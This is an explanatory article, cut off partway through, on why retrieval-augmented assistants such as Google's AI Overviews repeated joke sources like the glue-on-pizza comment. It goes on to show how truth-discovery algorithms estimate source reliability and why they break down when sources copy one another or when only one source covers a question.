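# Estimating source reliability when retrieval systems read sarcastic or pseudonymous web sources

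## How a joke on a web page becomes an assistant's answer

A retrieval-augmented assistant searches for documents and uses a language model (a program that generates text) to write an answer from them. The web it searches includes jokes, satire and advice posted under invented names. A page can match a question and still be false, so developers need a way to estimate how likely a claim is to be true, given who made it and where.

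The problem became widely known in May 2024, when Google opened AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. The feature puts a machine-written answer above the ordinary search results. Within days, users were sharing answers that advised them to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Google changed the system that month, but AI answers have since become more prominent. By May 2026, according to Axios' *The end of the internet's golden age* (2026), they had the main position in Google Search and the old list of links had become secondary.

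### Glue and rocks

The technology blogger Gruber (2024) copied both answers on 23 May. For the query "cheese not sticking to pizza", Google suggested mixing the cheese into the sauce, which Gruber said was also bad advice, and then adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue "to give it more tackiness".

Readers soon found the probable origin, an 11-year-old comment on the discussion site Reddit by an account named fucksmith. The full comment, reproduced in 80 Level's *People Are Baffled by Google's AI Unhinged Pizza Advice*, recommends "about 1/8 cup of Elmer's glue", promises extra tackiness and "a little unique flavor", and allows any other non-toxic glue. Google's answer repeats the quantity, the odd word "tackiness" and the condition that the glue be non-toxic. Landymore's *The Reason That Google’s AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza* adds that the comment had only eight upvotes from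 other readers, and that the top comment in the same thread gave the right answer, "Too much sauce, bro."

The commenter has not confirmed that the comment was a joke, and did not reply when asked by a reporter for The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*. It is still safe to infer that it was, since few people would sincerely recommend a particular glue as a pizza ingredient.

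When asked "how many rocks should i eat", Google replied that geologists at UC Berkeley recommended eating at least one small rock a day for the minerals and vitamins. It also cautioned that pebbles can get stuck in the large intestine. The recommendation comes from a 2021 article in The Onion, an American satirical newspaper, but Google linked to a copy on the website of ResFrac, a geological software company (*Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day*, 2021). ResFrac later explained that it had reposted the article because The Onion had illustrated it with a photograph of a geophysicist who was one of the company's advisers. Near the end, the copy includes a report that overzealous Americans have gone to hospital after trying to eat boulders.

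These answers were real, though many of the screenshots circulating at the time were fake. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* reports that its writer got a version of the rocks answer firsthand, but soon found that Google had stopped giving it. The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* reports that Google repeated another Onion joke, answering a question about the CIA's highlighters with "black", the punchline of a 2005 article.

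### From comment to answer, step by step

Google has never published a full account of how AI Overviews worked in May 2024. The closest thing is a patent, *Generative summaries for search results*, which Google applied for in March 2023 and received that September. Search Engine Land's *Google patent describes how the Search Generative Experience works* uses only the word "may" to connect the patent to the feature's experimental predecessor. That caution is right because a patent sets out a design with many optional parts. This one shows where a pipeline of this kind can lose information about an author, but it does not establish which parts were running when AI Overviews answered a question about pizza.

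The process begins when a user types a five-word query and leaves their other requirements unstated, including that the result be edible. At every later step, the system looks for text that fits those five words.

The system then retrieves documents that respond to the query and keeps a few of the best, perhaps two or three. A Reddit thread titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily" ranks well on relevance because it is close to a paraphrase of the question. A joke reply is also on topic, since the joke depends on the question, so relevance doesn't help distinguish it from a cook's advice.

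The patent includes a measure of trustworthiness at this stage, which the system can compute from a document's author, its domain or the links that point to it. For a forum page, the domain and links describe Reddit, or at best the thread, but not the individual commenter. Unless the system also scores individual accounts, it gives fucksmith the same rating as the whole site. Google may well have had the means to do better. Three months earlier it had bought access to Reddit's data feed, and in *An expanded partnership with Reddit* it said it expected "enhanced signals" that would help it understand Reddit content. It is not known whether any of those signals reached AI Overviews. The Daily Dot asked Google how heavily it weighted Reddit comments and did not get an immediate answer.

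The system then selects passages, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text. In the patent's design, it can pick a snippet that contains the query's words or similar words, or one whose embedding lies within a set distance of the query's. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. Landymore found it hard to see why the algorithm had singled out the glue comment from the thread. It was possibly because of word overlap, since the comment contains "cheese" twice and "stick" once, whereas "Too much sauce, bro" is correct but shares no words with the query.

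Selection also removes a comment from its context. A person reading the thread would have seen the username, the eight votes and the better answer at the top, and would have taken the glue suggestion less seriously. A snippet doesn't have to include any of this information. The patent lets the system attach an identifier for the source document, but an identifier for a Reddit page doesn't describe the person who wrote one comment on it.

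In the generation step the model receives the passages, possibly with an instruction such as "summarize the following content", and writes the answer. Summarising preserves what a text asserts and discards how the author put it. "I recommend" became "You can also add". The remarks about flavour and about liking Elmer's school glue, which are the best evidence of a joke inside the comment itself, are missing from Google's version. They may have dropped out here or at the selection of passages; the finished answer gives no way to tell. Chirag Shah, who studies online search at the University of Washington, put the fault in both halves of the process when he spoke to the reporter for MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong*. The post looked relevant, and "the generation part of the process doesn't question that". (Shah thought it highly likely that the feature worked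 by retrieval-augmented generation; Google would not confirm it.)

The rocks answer also omitted its source, The Onion, but kept the attribution "According to UC Berkeley geologists", who are characters in the joke. Most American readers would have recognized the claim as satire if they had seen The Onion's name.

The system adds citations last. Under the patent, it links a portion of the answer to a document when it determines that the document's content can verify that portion. This tests groundedness, which is whether the cited pages support what the answer says, regardless of whether it is true. The glue advice passes because the comment does recommend glue. The link leads back to the username and the thread, but the user has to click it to see them.

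An answer can also be wrong because the system misreads a sound source. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell asked Google how many Muslim presidents the United States had had, and the overview named Barack Obama. MIT Technology Review traced this to a chapter in an academic book whose title is a question about whether Obama was America's first Muslim president. No method for weighing sources would have caught that error, so it should be treated separately from the glue and rocks answers, where the system reproduced its source quite well.

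### Google's account and its remedies

On 30 May 2024 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published the company's explanation. Google argued that AI Overviews generally do not "hallucinate", or make things up, because the feature shows only information that top web results back up. It attributed the feature's mistakes to misread queries, misread nuances of language, or a shortage of good pages.

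Google attributed the rocks answer to a scarcity of serious web pages on the question. It said that almost nobody had asked the question before the screenshots spread, and that the overview had "faithfully linked" to one of the few sites that addressed it. That phrase is accurate, and it amounts to a claim that the answer was grounded in its source. For the glue answer, Google blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums, though it otherwise valued forums as a source of first-hand information.

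Google reported more than a dozen technical changes. It had improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should not trigger an overview, limited the use of satire and humour, and cut back on user-generated content where it could mislead. It had also stopped showing overviews for some queries where they had not helped, and tightened the rules for health topics. These measures apply to whole classes of queries and pages, and none of them, as Google described them, estimates whether a particular forum author is reliable or is joking in a particular post. Keeping forum comments out of cooking answers removes the suggestion to use glue, but it also removes sensible replies such as "Too much sauce, bro".

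Google also reported finding content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview, but that figure counts harmful or obscene material and excludes answers that are merely wrong. On accuracy, it said only that overviews were on par with featured snippets, an older feature that quotes a web page at the top of the results, and it published no accuracy rate for either.

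Google had first argued that such queries were "generally very uncommon". Platformer objected that how to get cheese to stick to pizza is a common search, and that the older search engine had handled it. Platformer has the stronger argument about the glue, since the thread itself contained a usable answer, but Google has the stronger one about the rocks.

In June 2024, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) relayed a finding from The Verge that a user who asked how much glue to add to pizza still got the old recommendation, now with a citation to a Business Insider article about the original blunder. Roytburg's colleagues at Fortune tried similar searches and got no overview.

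### Data voids

Google attributed the rocks answer to a "data void", a term coined by Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses the term for searches where an engine has little relevant material, none, or only material that is "deeply problematic". Here, a data void means a search topic on which little or no serious content exists.

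A search engine ranks whatever pages exist, so a poor page can reach the top when few others cover the topic. Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Most of the first page of results for it consisted of weather and property listings that websites generate automatically for every town. Anyone who wrote a few pages about the place and did a little search optimisation could have joined them. The first page is nearly all that matters, since fewer than 3% of Bing queries led anyone to the second.

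Golebiewski and boyd worried mainly about manipulators who look for such voids and fill them on purpose, a practice that has since reached AI assistants too. A comedy writer and a software company with a sense of humour filled the void around edible rocks by accident. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages does not fix a void, because new ones can replace them until somebody writes something good.

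The assistant's other option is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence is too thin. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalled that when the two researchers began their work, search engines never told users there was not enough information, because their designers had built them to always return something. A fluent paragraph built from ten poor links hides their poor quality, which readers could at least see in a list.

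### Sources and their authors

A source here is the website, forum account or named person that a claim is attributed to. It can be hard to identify. The claim that people should eat rocks, for example, could be attributed to ResFrac's website, to The Onion or to the invented geologists. A system that chooses ResFrac will treat the claim as coming from a respectable engineering firm.

Source reliability is the probability that a claim made by a given source is true. Coverage is the share of questions on which a source says anything relevant. If a geology website addresses 30 of the 1,000 questions that users ask and answers 27 of them correctly, its coverage is 3% and its reliability, estimated from that sample, is 90%. A source can have high reliability and low coverage, or the reverse. Medical sites are far more reliable than The Onion on what to eat, but they had almost no coverage of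 how many rocks to eat.

A single-source query is a question for which all the retrieved evidence traces back to one source, even if that evidence appears on several pages. The Onion's article and ResFrac's copy, for example, are two pages on two domains with one origin. The Business Insider story that Google cited in June added a third-party publisher to the glue claim but no evidence for it. Data voids tend to produce single-source queries because there may be only one page to retrieve. The pizza question was neither a data void nor a single-source query, since many people have written about it, but the glue claim still appeared in the answer.

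The same sentence recommending glue could be an honest error, a lie, sarcasm or satire. Someone who writes it in honest error believes it. A liar wants readers to believe something the liar does not. A sarcastic author means something other than the literal content, often the opposite, and normally counts on the audience to notice. Satire is invented or exaggerated content, often in the form of news, that its author publishes to amuse or criticise, and it also relies on the audience knowing that it is a joke.

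A source's past errors or lies give some indication of how reliable its next claim will be. But a sarcastic author may be right every time he is serious, so a single reliability figure for his account, averaged over his serious and sarcastic posts, would be inaccurate for both.

Tracking a source's reliability requires a name that persists. A pseudonymous source is an author known only by a lasting invented name, so readers can look up the account's past posts without knowing who wrote them. An anonymous author leaves nothing to connect one post with another. In practice the distinction is not always clear, because an account that someone opens for a single comment has a name but no history.

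Researchers use three kinds of methods to fill in information the pipeline loses. Truth discovery uses patterns of agreement among sources to estimate which claims are true and, at the same time, which sources are reliable. Sarcasm detection estimates whether an author means a remark literally. Credibility modelling estimates how far to trust a source, using evidence beyond the claim itself, such as the author's history or a credibility label (an external rating of the source).

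## What agreement among many sources can reveal

Researchers have developed truth discovery over about two decades, mainly for websites that list the same facts and disagree about them. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with a Google search for the height of Mount Everest. The top results included 29,002 feet, the most common figure of 29,035 feet, and the correct figure of 29,029 feet, which came from Wikipedia. A majority vote would choose the wrong height because it treats all sources as equally reliable.

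A weighted vote could do better, but the system starts without weights. Truth discovery methods get them from a circular principle: a source that often makes true claims is reliable, and a claim that reliable sources support is probably true. The methods start with a guess about either the sources' reliability or the claims' truth, use it to estimate the other, and alternate between the two until the estimates settle.

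This approach is limited when there is little data, as the survey's own example shows. Three sources give the birthplaces of six politicians. Two of them say Barack Obama was born in Kenya, so a majority vote returns Kenya. Li and colleagues show truth discovery returning Hawaii, the answer given by Source 2, which is right about all six. But Sources 2 and 3 are each in the majority four times. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 about George Washington and with Source 3 about Obama, and the patterns of agreement for Sources 2 and 3 are otherwise the same. A method that uses only agreement therefore has no grounds for preferring Source 2 to Source 3. It would need more questions or outside knowledge.

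### How much each vote should count

Suppose for now that each source has a known reliability. Take a yes/no question whose two answers start out equally likely, and a source with reliability p that answers "yes". If the true answer is yes, the source gives that answer with probability p. If the true answer is no, it answers "yes" by mistake with probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the source's answer multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p/(1 − p). If sources err independently, their factors multiply. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so each source adds this amount to the answer it supports:

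weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

The answer with the larger total is more probable, so no other way of counting the same votes will be right more often.

A source with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20. Two sources at 0.6 that give the opposite answer have a combined weight of only 0.81, so the better source outweighs them, and its answer has an 80% chance of being right. Two opposing sources at 0.8 have a combined weight of 2.77 and outweigh it, though their answer has only a 64% chance of being right. A source at 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and has a weight of zero. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, since an answer from a source that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite answer.

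Most questions have more than two possible answers. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009), which much later work builds on, assumes that each question has n equally likely false answers. The weight becomes ln(np/(1 − p)), which is the yes/no formula when n is 1. Every weight rises with n because independent sources that make mistakes will usually make different ones, so agreement is less likely to be a coincidence. For example, there are many wrong ways to keep cheese on a pizza, so even mediocre cooks provide strong evidence if they independently recommend the same method. This can change which answer wins. With ten possible false answers, two sources at 0.6 have a combined weight of 5.42 and outweigh one source at 0.9, which has 4.50, though they would not on a yes/no question.

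### Estimating reliability and truth together

In practice the reliabilities are unknown. The 2009 paper's algorithm, called Accu, estimates them as follows when no source copies from another:

1. Give every source the same starting reliability A(s), such as 0.8.
2. For each possible answer v to a question, add up the weights of the sources s that support it: C(v) = Σ ln(nA(s)/(1 − A(s))).
3. Convert these totals into probabilities: P(v) = exp(C(v)) / Σ exp(C(v′)), where the sum in the denominator covers all n + 1 possible answers.
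4. Set each source's reliability to the average probability of its claims: A(s) = Σ P(v)/m, where m is the number of claims it makes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the reliabilities stop changing, then choose the most probable answer to each question.

For example, suppose four web pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. Each page has a reliability of 0.6, and there are ten possible false answers, so each vote has a weight of 2.7. The totals are 10.8 and 5.4, which become probabilities of 99.5% and 0.4%. Step 4 then averages 0.004 into the reliability of each page that answered "Kenyan", so that page's votes on every other question count for less in the next round.

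Since all sources start out equal, the first round is a majority vote. Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, proves this for a closely related model, in which reliability affects the answers only from the second round on. Later rounds build on the result of the first vote, which helps if the sources' errors are independent. In a simulation by Berti-Equille with 13 independent sources, whose reliabilities ranged from 0.30 to 0.92, majority voting got 97.8% of 160 questions right and a method of this kind got 99.2%.

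### Variants of the algorithm

Dawid and Skene published that method in 1979. It alternates between the same two estimates, using a general statistical procedure called expectation-maximisation. The full version estimates a table of error rates for each source, such as how often it answers B when the truth is A. This table can describe an inspector who never misses a fault but raises many false alarms, which a single reliability figure can't do. The simplified "one-coin" version estimates one reliability figure per source.

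TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2008, applied Bayesian analysis to conflicting websites. It calculates a claim's probability as the probability that at least one of its supporters is right. Two supporters that are each 60% likely to be right thus give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%, and ten give 99.99%, however many other sources disagree. TruthFinder reduces this overconfidence with a "dampening factor". In the model of Dong and colleagues, a vote for one answer instead lowers the probability of the others. They kept TruthFinder's idea of giving a claim some credit when sources support similar claims. For instance, a source that lists a researcher's employer as "UW" may well mean "UWisc".

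Other versions use optimisation instead of probabilities. They look for the answers and source weights that minimise the total weighted distance between the sources' claims and those answers. This suits numbers, because a claim of 29,035 feet then counts as a smaller mistake than one of 20,000. Li and colleagues point out that solving the problem leads to much the same back-and-forth updates.

A variant called PopAccu drops the assumption that all false answers are equally likely and estimates their popularity from the data. Agreement on a popular misconception then counts for less than agreement on an unusual answer.

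### When sources copy each other

Copying breaks the algorithm because it creates agreement without independent evidence. Suppose five websites answer two yes/no questions. All five are right about one of them. On the other, two sites are right and three have copied the same false claim. If every site starts at 0.6, the algorithm produces these estimates:

| Round | Probability of the false claim | Reliability of each copying site | Reliability of each correct site |
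|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 3 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.50 |

The system's final estimates give a reliability of nearly 1 to the copying sites, which are right half the time, and only 0.5 to the sites that are always right. If the system counted the three copies as one source, the true claim would win the first vote by two to one, and the later rounds would favour the accurate sites.

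Dong and colleagues detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Sources often agree on a true answer because it is true, but two independent sources rarely choose the same false answer out of many. If each source has error rate ε and there are n possible false answers, two independent sources give the same false answer with probability ε²/n. If one source copies a share c of its data from the other, the probability is cε + (1 − c)ε²/n.

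The paper's bookshop experiment used an error rate of ε = 0.2, n = 100 possible false answers, and a probability of c = 0.8 that a copier copies any given answer. With these settings, two sources make the same mistake with probability 0.0004 if they are independent and about 0.16 if one copies the other, so one shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. A shared true answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by five. The test is much weaker when there are few possible false answers. With two, a shared mistake multiplies the odds by only about 8.

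The algorithm then discounts each vote by the chance that the source copied it. It goes through a claim's supporters in order and multiplies each one's vote by 1 − cP for every supporter already counted, where P is the probability that the two are dependent. If c is 0.8 and three sources support a claim, with a 40% chance that any two are dependent, their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46, for a total of 2.14 instead of 3.

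In the paper's main example, five sources name the employers of five database researchers. One source is right every time, and two others copied from a third and added some errors of their own. A majority vote gets the employer wrong for three researchers, while the full algorithm gets all five right by the fourth round. By the eleventh round, the estimated reliability of the correct source has risen from 0.52 to 0.97, and that of the copied source has fallen from 0.53 to 0.40.

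This method is circular too, since the system has to know which answers are false before it can find shared mistakes. If the copies win the first vote, the system treats their shared mistakes as true. Dong and colleagues therefore check for copying before the first vote, allowing for any shared answer to be false. Berti-Equille tested a version that relies on the current estimate of the truth, adding more and more simulated sources that all gave the same wrong answers to science questions. That version was only about 46% accurate. Accuracy was about 86% when the system knew that the added sources had a common origin, and about 72% when it grouped sources by how often they agreed, whether or not they seemed right.

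The 2009 paper also simulated deliberate falsification against 25 ordinary sources. Even 1,000 falsifiers could not change one answer if they copied everything from a single member of their group. But four were enough if the copied member was right about everything else and the copiers filled in about a fifth of their other data at random. Changing five answers this way took more than 700 falsifiers. A generally reliable source can therefore do damage with a single false claim, and the same mathematics applies if the claim is a joke rather than a lie.

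### Knowledge-Based Trust

These methods need a table of questions and answers, which web pages don't usually provide. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) addressed this by using 16 extraction programs to turn web pages into simple facts with a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The programs often misread pages, and did so far more often than the pages themselves were wrong, so an algorithm that didn't separate the two kinds of error would count extraction errors as errors on the pages.

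In the paper's example, four of eight pages give Obama's nationality as USA, two give Kenya, and two don't mention it. Together, five programs of varying quality extract "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times from these pages, which makes the two answers look tied.

The team therefore added a layer to the model. The model first estimates the probability that a page makes a given claim, based on which programs found the claim, how often each program misses real claims and how often it produces spurious ones. It then runs the weighted vote on these estimated claims. A page's reliability is the average probability that its claims are true, weighted by how likely the page is to have made each one.

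The team applied the model to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. When a page had too few facts, the model could pool its data with data from other pages on the same site. A manual check of 100 sites that scored above 0.9 found 85 trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site where most of the facts were that the films are in Hindi. The check didn't cover low-scoring sites, so it doesn't measure how many trustworthy sites the method missed.

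The scores had little to do with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for Knowledge-Based Trust. Forums also often scored badly. For example, one answer on Yahoo Answers said the Welsh actress Catherine Zeta-Jones was from New Zealand.

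A low score for forums is reasonable on average, and it might have kept the glue comment out of Google's answer. But a score for a whole site also penalizes its sensible commenters, as do Google's later limits on user-generated content. The model could in principle treat each account as a source, though most accounts would have too few extractable facts. Cooking advice is also hard to express as a subject, a property and a value.

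When Dong and colleagues set the starting reliabilities using Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of giving every source 0.8, the model's squared error in judging facts fell from 0.105 to 0.054. Some of that gain may be an artefact, since Freebase also supplied many of the answers used for the test. The model didn't account for sources copying from one another, and the team wrote that detecting this among billions of web sources remained an open problem.

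### Tests on books, stocks and flights

The 2009 paper tested its algorithms on 877 online bookshops that listed who wrote 1,263 books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote got 71% of the author lists right. Accounting for reliability alone raised this to 79%, and accounting for copying alone raised it to 83%. Accounting for both raised it to 87%, or 89% with credit for similar answers. The most-copied shops were not especially good. Ten shops each seemed to have more than ten copiers, and a majority vote among those ten was right only 58% of the time.

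Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, ran a larger test on data that websites store in databases and display in response to searches. They collected figures for 1,000 stocks from 55 websites in July 2011 and details of 1,200 flights from 38 websites that December. The websites disagreed on 70% of the items, although the researchers had expected clean data. The table shows the share of values that some of the methods got right, on one day and on average over the month.

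| Method | Stocks, one day | Stocks, month | Flights, one day | Flights, month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 90.8% | 92.2% | 86.4% | 88.7% |
| TruthFinder | 91.1% | 93.0% | 79.3% | 81.8% |
| Basic iterative algorithm | 89.9% | 92.2% | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| PopAccu | 89.2% | 91.2% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| Separate reliability for each type of data | 93.0% | 94.1% | 83.3% | 95.6% |
| Copy detection | 89.2% | 88.4% | 94.3% | 98.7% |

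No method was best on both datasets. On the single day of flights, only four of the 15 advanced methods beat a majority vote, because poor sources copied from one another. One group of five flight sites shared data that was 71% accurate, and a group of four shared data that was 53% accurate. Because the sites in each group agreed, the methods gave them high reliability estimates and gave low ones to sites with the right times. Majority voting improved from 86.4% to 92.7% when the researchers kept only one site from each copying group.

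The weighted vote worked well, but the reliability estimates were inaccurate. When Li and colleagues supplied reliabilities measured against the correct answers, all 15 methods beat a majority vote on the flight data, and TruthFinder rose from 79.3% to 95.7%. This is good evidence for measuring reliability independently of agreement among sources where possible, for example by checking a sample of each source's claims.

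Copy detection worked very well for flights but did worse than a majority vote for stocks. It treated figures that were very close to the truth as false, so sites with the same small rounding difference looked like copiers. The stock sites that actually copied mostly had good data, so removing them helped less.

Adding more sources didn't always help. When the researchers added websites in order of quality, most methods did best with the first five stock sites and the first nine flight sites, then got worse as more were added. The best single stock site supplied 93% of the correct values, as many as the best method got by combining all 55.

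The scores depend on what the researchers accepted as correct. For flights, they used the airlines' own websites, which is sensible. For stocks, they took a vote among five well-known financial sites, so the test partly measures agreement with those sites. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017), a comparison of twelve truth discovery methods, reports that knowing the correct answers to only a small share of the questions can bias such rankings.

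Speed also limits how an assistant can use these methods. Copy detection took 855 seconds for one day of stock data. Truth discovery and copy correction work on a whole collection of claims at once, whereas a live system has to decide about one claim immediately (*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 2026). An assistant would probably have to calculate reliabilities in advance and look them up when a user asks a question.

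### How well web text meets the assumptions

The mathematics assumes that sources err independently, have stable reliability, answer enough of the same questions, and mean their claims literally. Stock and flight websites violate some of these assumptions, and ordinary web text violates all of them more seriously.

Sources are no longer independent when a story spreads from one to another. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. A word-for-word copy, such as ResFrac's repost of the Onion article about eating rocks, is easy to find by comparing texts, but a paraphrase is harder to find, especially if its author doesn't name a source.

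Sources can also make the same mistakes without copying a particular claim. Berti-Equille's main experiment gave 160 exam questions to 13 sources, which were versions of five language models. Six of the sources were versions of the same weak model, and each was right less than half the time. A majority vote of all 13 got 62.4% of the questions right. Repeatedly estimating each source's reliability lowered this to 51.3%, because the six weak versions agreed with one another and the method gave them more weight. Counting each family of models as roughly one vote got 71.6% right.

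But discounting agreement is a mistake when the sources that agree are the best ones. After Berti-Equille added ten near-copies of the strongest version, a majority vote reached 80.8%, while the discounted vote stayed at 71% to 72%. Neither of two candidate statistics could distinguish the two situations without some correct answers. With correct answers to 20 questions, choosing the best single source beat every method of combining sources on three of the four sets of questions.

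Counting all reports with a common origin as one vote can also be wrong. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates how much weight such reports deserve in a simple case, where three reports derive from one origin and each may contain errors of its own. If all three agree, together they are worth between one and three independent reports, depending on how closely they follow the origin. If they split two to one, they are worth exactly one report for the majority side. A news article whose reporter checked a rumour before repeating it therefore deserves some weight, though less than an independent investigation.

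Stable reliability is a fair assumption for databases. Over a month, accuracy varied little for about 60% of the stock and flight sites, with a standard deviation below 5 percentage points. But StockSmart stopped updating its data on 1 June 2011, and by July only 6% of its values were correct. Reliability also varied by subject, and estimating it separately for each type of figure helped with the stock data. Separate estimates could also work for a forum account that is good on plumbing and poor on medicine. They would not work for an account that alternates between jokes and advice on the same subject, unless the system could first identify the jokes.

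Overlap was high in the stock data, where two thirds of the websites covered the average item, and lower in the flight data, where about one third did. Only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops had ten or more books in common. Ordinary web pages offer far less to compare. On more than a billion pages, the extraction programs behind Knowledge-Based Trust found only one fact per page, and when a query has only one source, there is no agreement to measure.

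Researchers have written little about whether sources mean their claims literally. In their survey, Li and colleagues attribute conflicts among sources to errors, missing records, typos and out-of-date data. A decade later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) listed almost the same causes in the abstract of a survey with the same main title. Neither list includes sarcasm or satire. Even in databases, sources can conflict because they mean different things. In a sample of conflicting stock data that Li and colleagues checked by hand, 46% of the conflicts came from ambiguity, as when one website gave a quarterly dividend and another gave the annual one.

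The extra layer in Knowledge-Based Trust comes closest to a remedy, because it lets the system identify cases where a page never made the claim a program extracted from it. This is roughly what happens when a program reads a sarcastic comment literally. But the model detects bad extractions largely from disagreement among the programs, and programs that read literally would all extract the same advice from the glue comment.

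Truth discovery could still have rejected glue as an answer to the pizza question, without detecting the joke, because many cooks have answered that question independently and few recommend glue. This works only if jokes are less common than serious answers. If dozens of users repeat a popular joke in their own words, the algorithm will count each of them as an independent source and raise its estimate of their reliability on everything else they have written.

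## Why the methods fail when one source covers the question

Truth discovery compares claims from different sources, so it cannot work when a search returns a single page, as may happen with a question like how many rocks a person should eat.

Questions that only one source covers are common. Li, Li and colleagues (2014), in *A Confidence-Aware Approach for Truth Discovery on Long-Tail Data*, tested their method on Wikipedia edits about city populations. The dataset has 50,561 claims about 43,071 facts, so more than four fifths of the facts have only one claim each.

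### A vote with one candidate

If a weighted vote has only one candidate, that candidate wins whether its weight is 0.1 or 10. Methods for numerical data take a weighted average instead, but the average of one claim is that claim, whatever its weight. Li and colleagues note in their survey that most methods return the claimed value when no source disagrees. The exception they mention is a method that allows "unknown" as an answer.

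The probability that comes with the answer isn't informative either. In the Accu algorithm, a claim whose only supporter has reliability A gets a score of nA/(1 − A), and each of the n rival answers gets a score of 1. The claim's probability is therefore

(nA/(1 − A)) / (nA/(1 − A) + n) = A

If the programmer sets every source's initial reliability to 0.8, the algorithm assigns an 80% probability to a claim that only one source makes. It then updates the source's reliability to the average probability of its claims. If the source is alone on every question, that average is also 0.8, so the algorithm stops. With a starting value of 0.6, it would have stopped at 0.6.

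Sometimes none of the candidate answers is true. *Modeling Truth Existence in Truth Discovery* (2015) calls questions like this "no-truth questions" and notes that they are hard to tell apart from other questions without prior knowledge. The rocks query was close to being one, because few people had any reason to publish the right answer, which is zero.

### Why it takes three sources

Estimating reliability from agreement requires a minimum number of sources, even with unlimited questions. One model for yes/no questions gives each source two unknown rates: how often it answers "yes" when the truth is yes, and how often it answers "yes" when the truth is no. The share of questions whose true answer is yes is also unknown, so K sources give 2K + 1 unknowns. The data are the frequencies of the 2^K possible answer patterns, which add up to one, so only 2^K − 1 of them are independent.

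One source therefore gives one number for three unknowns, two sources give three numbers for five unknowns, and three sources give seven numbers for seven unknowns. Matching counts don't prove that the solution is unique, but *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), an overview of the field, cites proofs that three sources are enough if they answer enough of the same questions, their answers carry information about the truth, and their errors are independent once the truth is fixed.

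*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) gives an example of the problem with two sources. Half of the true answers are yes. Both sources answer "yes" 31% of the time, both answer "no" 31% of the time, and each of the two possible disagreements occurs 19% of the time. One source could be right 90% of the time and the other 65%, or the other way round, or both could be right 74.5% of the time. All three possibilities produce the same frequencies, so collecting more answers doesn't help distinguish them.

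A third source settles the matter. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, replace each source's reliability p with θ = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a source that is always right, 0 for a coin flip and −1 for a source that is always wrong. If two sources err independently, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree is the product of their θ values. Call this C₁₂ for sources 1 and 2. Two sources reveal only the product, but with three sources

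θ₁² = C₁₂C₁₃/C₂₃

Suppose the two sources above agree 62% of the time, and a third agrees with the first 74% of the time and with the second 59% of the time. The three products are 0.24, 0.48 and 0.18. This gives θ₁² = 0.64, so θ₁ is 0.8 and the first source is right 90% of the time.

However, θ₁ could also be −0.8. If all three sources were wrong as often as they now seem to be right, they would agree just as often. Bonald and Combes rule this out by assuming that the sources' average θ is positive. Agreement between the sources can't show whether that assumption is true, so three pranksters who reliably give the wrong answer to yes/no questions look the same as three experts.

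Low coverage also greatly increases the amount of data needed. Bonald and Combes show that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/α², where α is the fraction of questions each source answers, because two sources both answer a given question only α² of the time. Reaching the same accuracy takes about 1,100 times as many questions at 3% coverage as at full coverage.

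Two sources can be enough in a special case that Hui and Walter described in 1980. The questions must fall into two groups with different shares of "yes" answers, and each source must have the same error rates in both groups. Each group then supplies three numbers, giving six for six unknowns. Hanada and Futami build on this result but also prove that with one source, infinitely many error rates fit the data.

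### Sources with short records

A system can instead check a source's past claims against facts it already knows, but most sources have made few claims. In another of the datasets used to test the 2014 method, 607,819 Wikipedia editors made about 1.37 million claims about people's lives, an average of just over two each. An editor whose only claim is correct has a measured reliability of 100%, and so an infinite weight in a vote.

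The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls estimates from small samples towards a value chosen in advance. For example, a Beta(3,2) prior treats every source as if it had already made five claims and got three right:

estimated reliability = (3 + correct claims)/(5 + checked claims)

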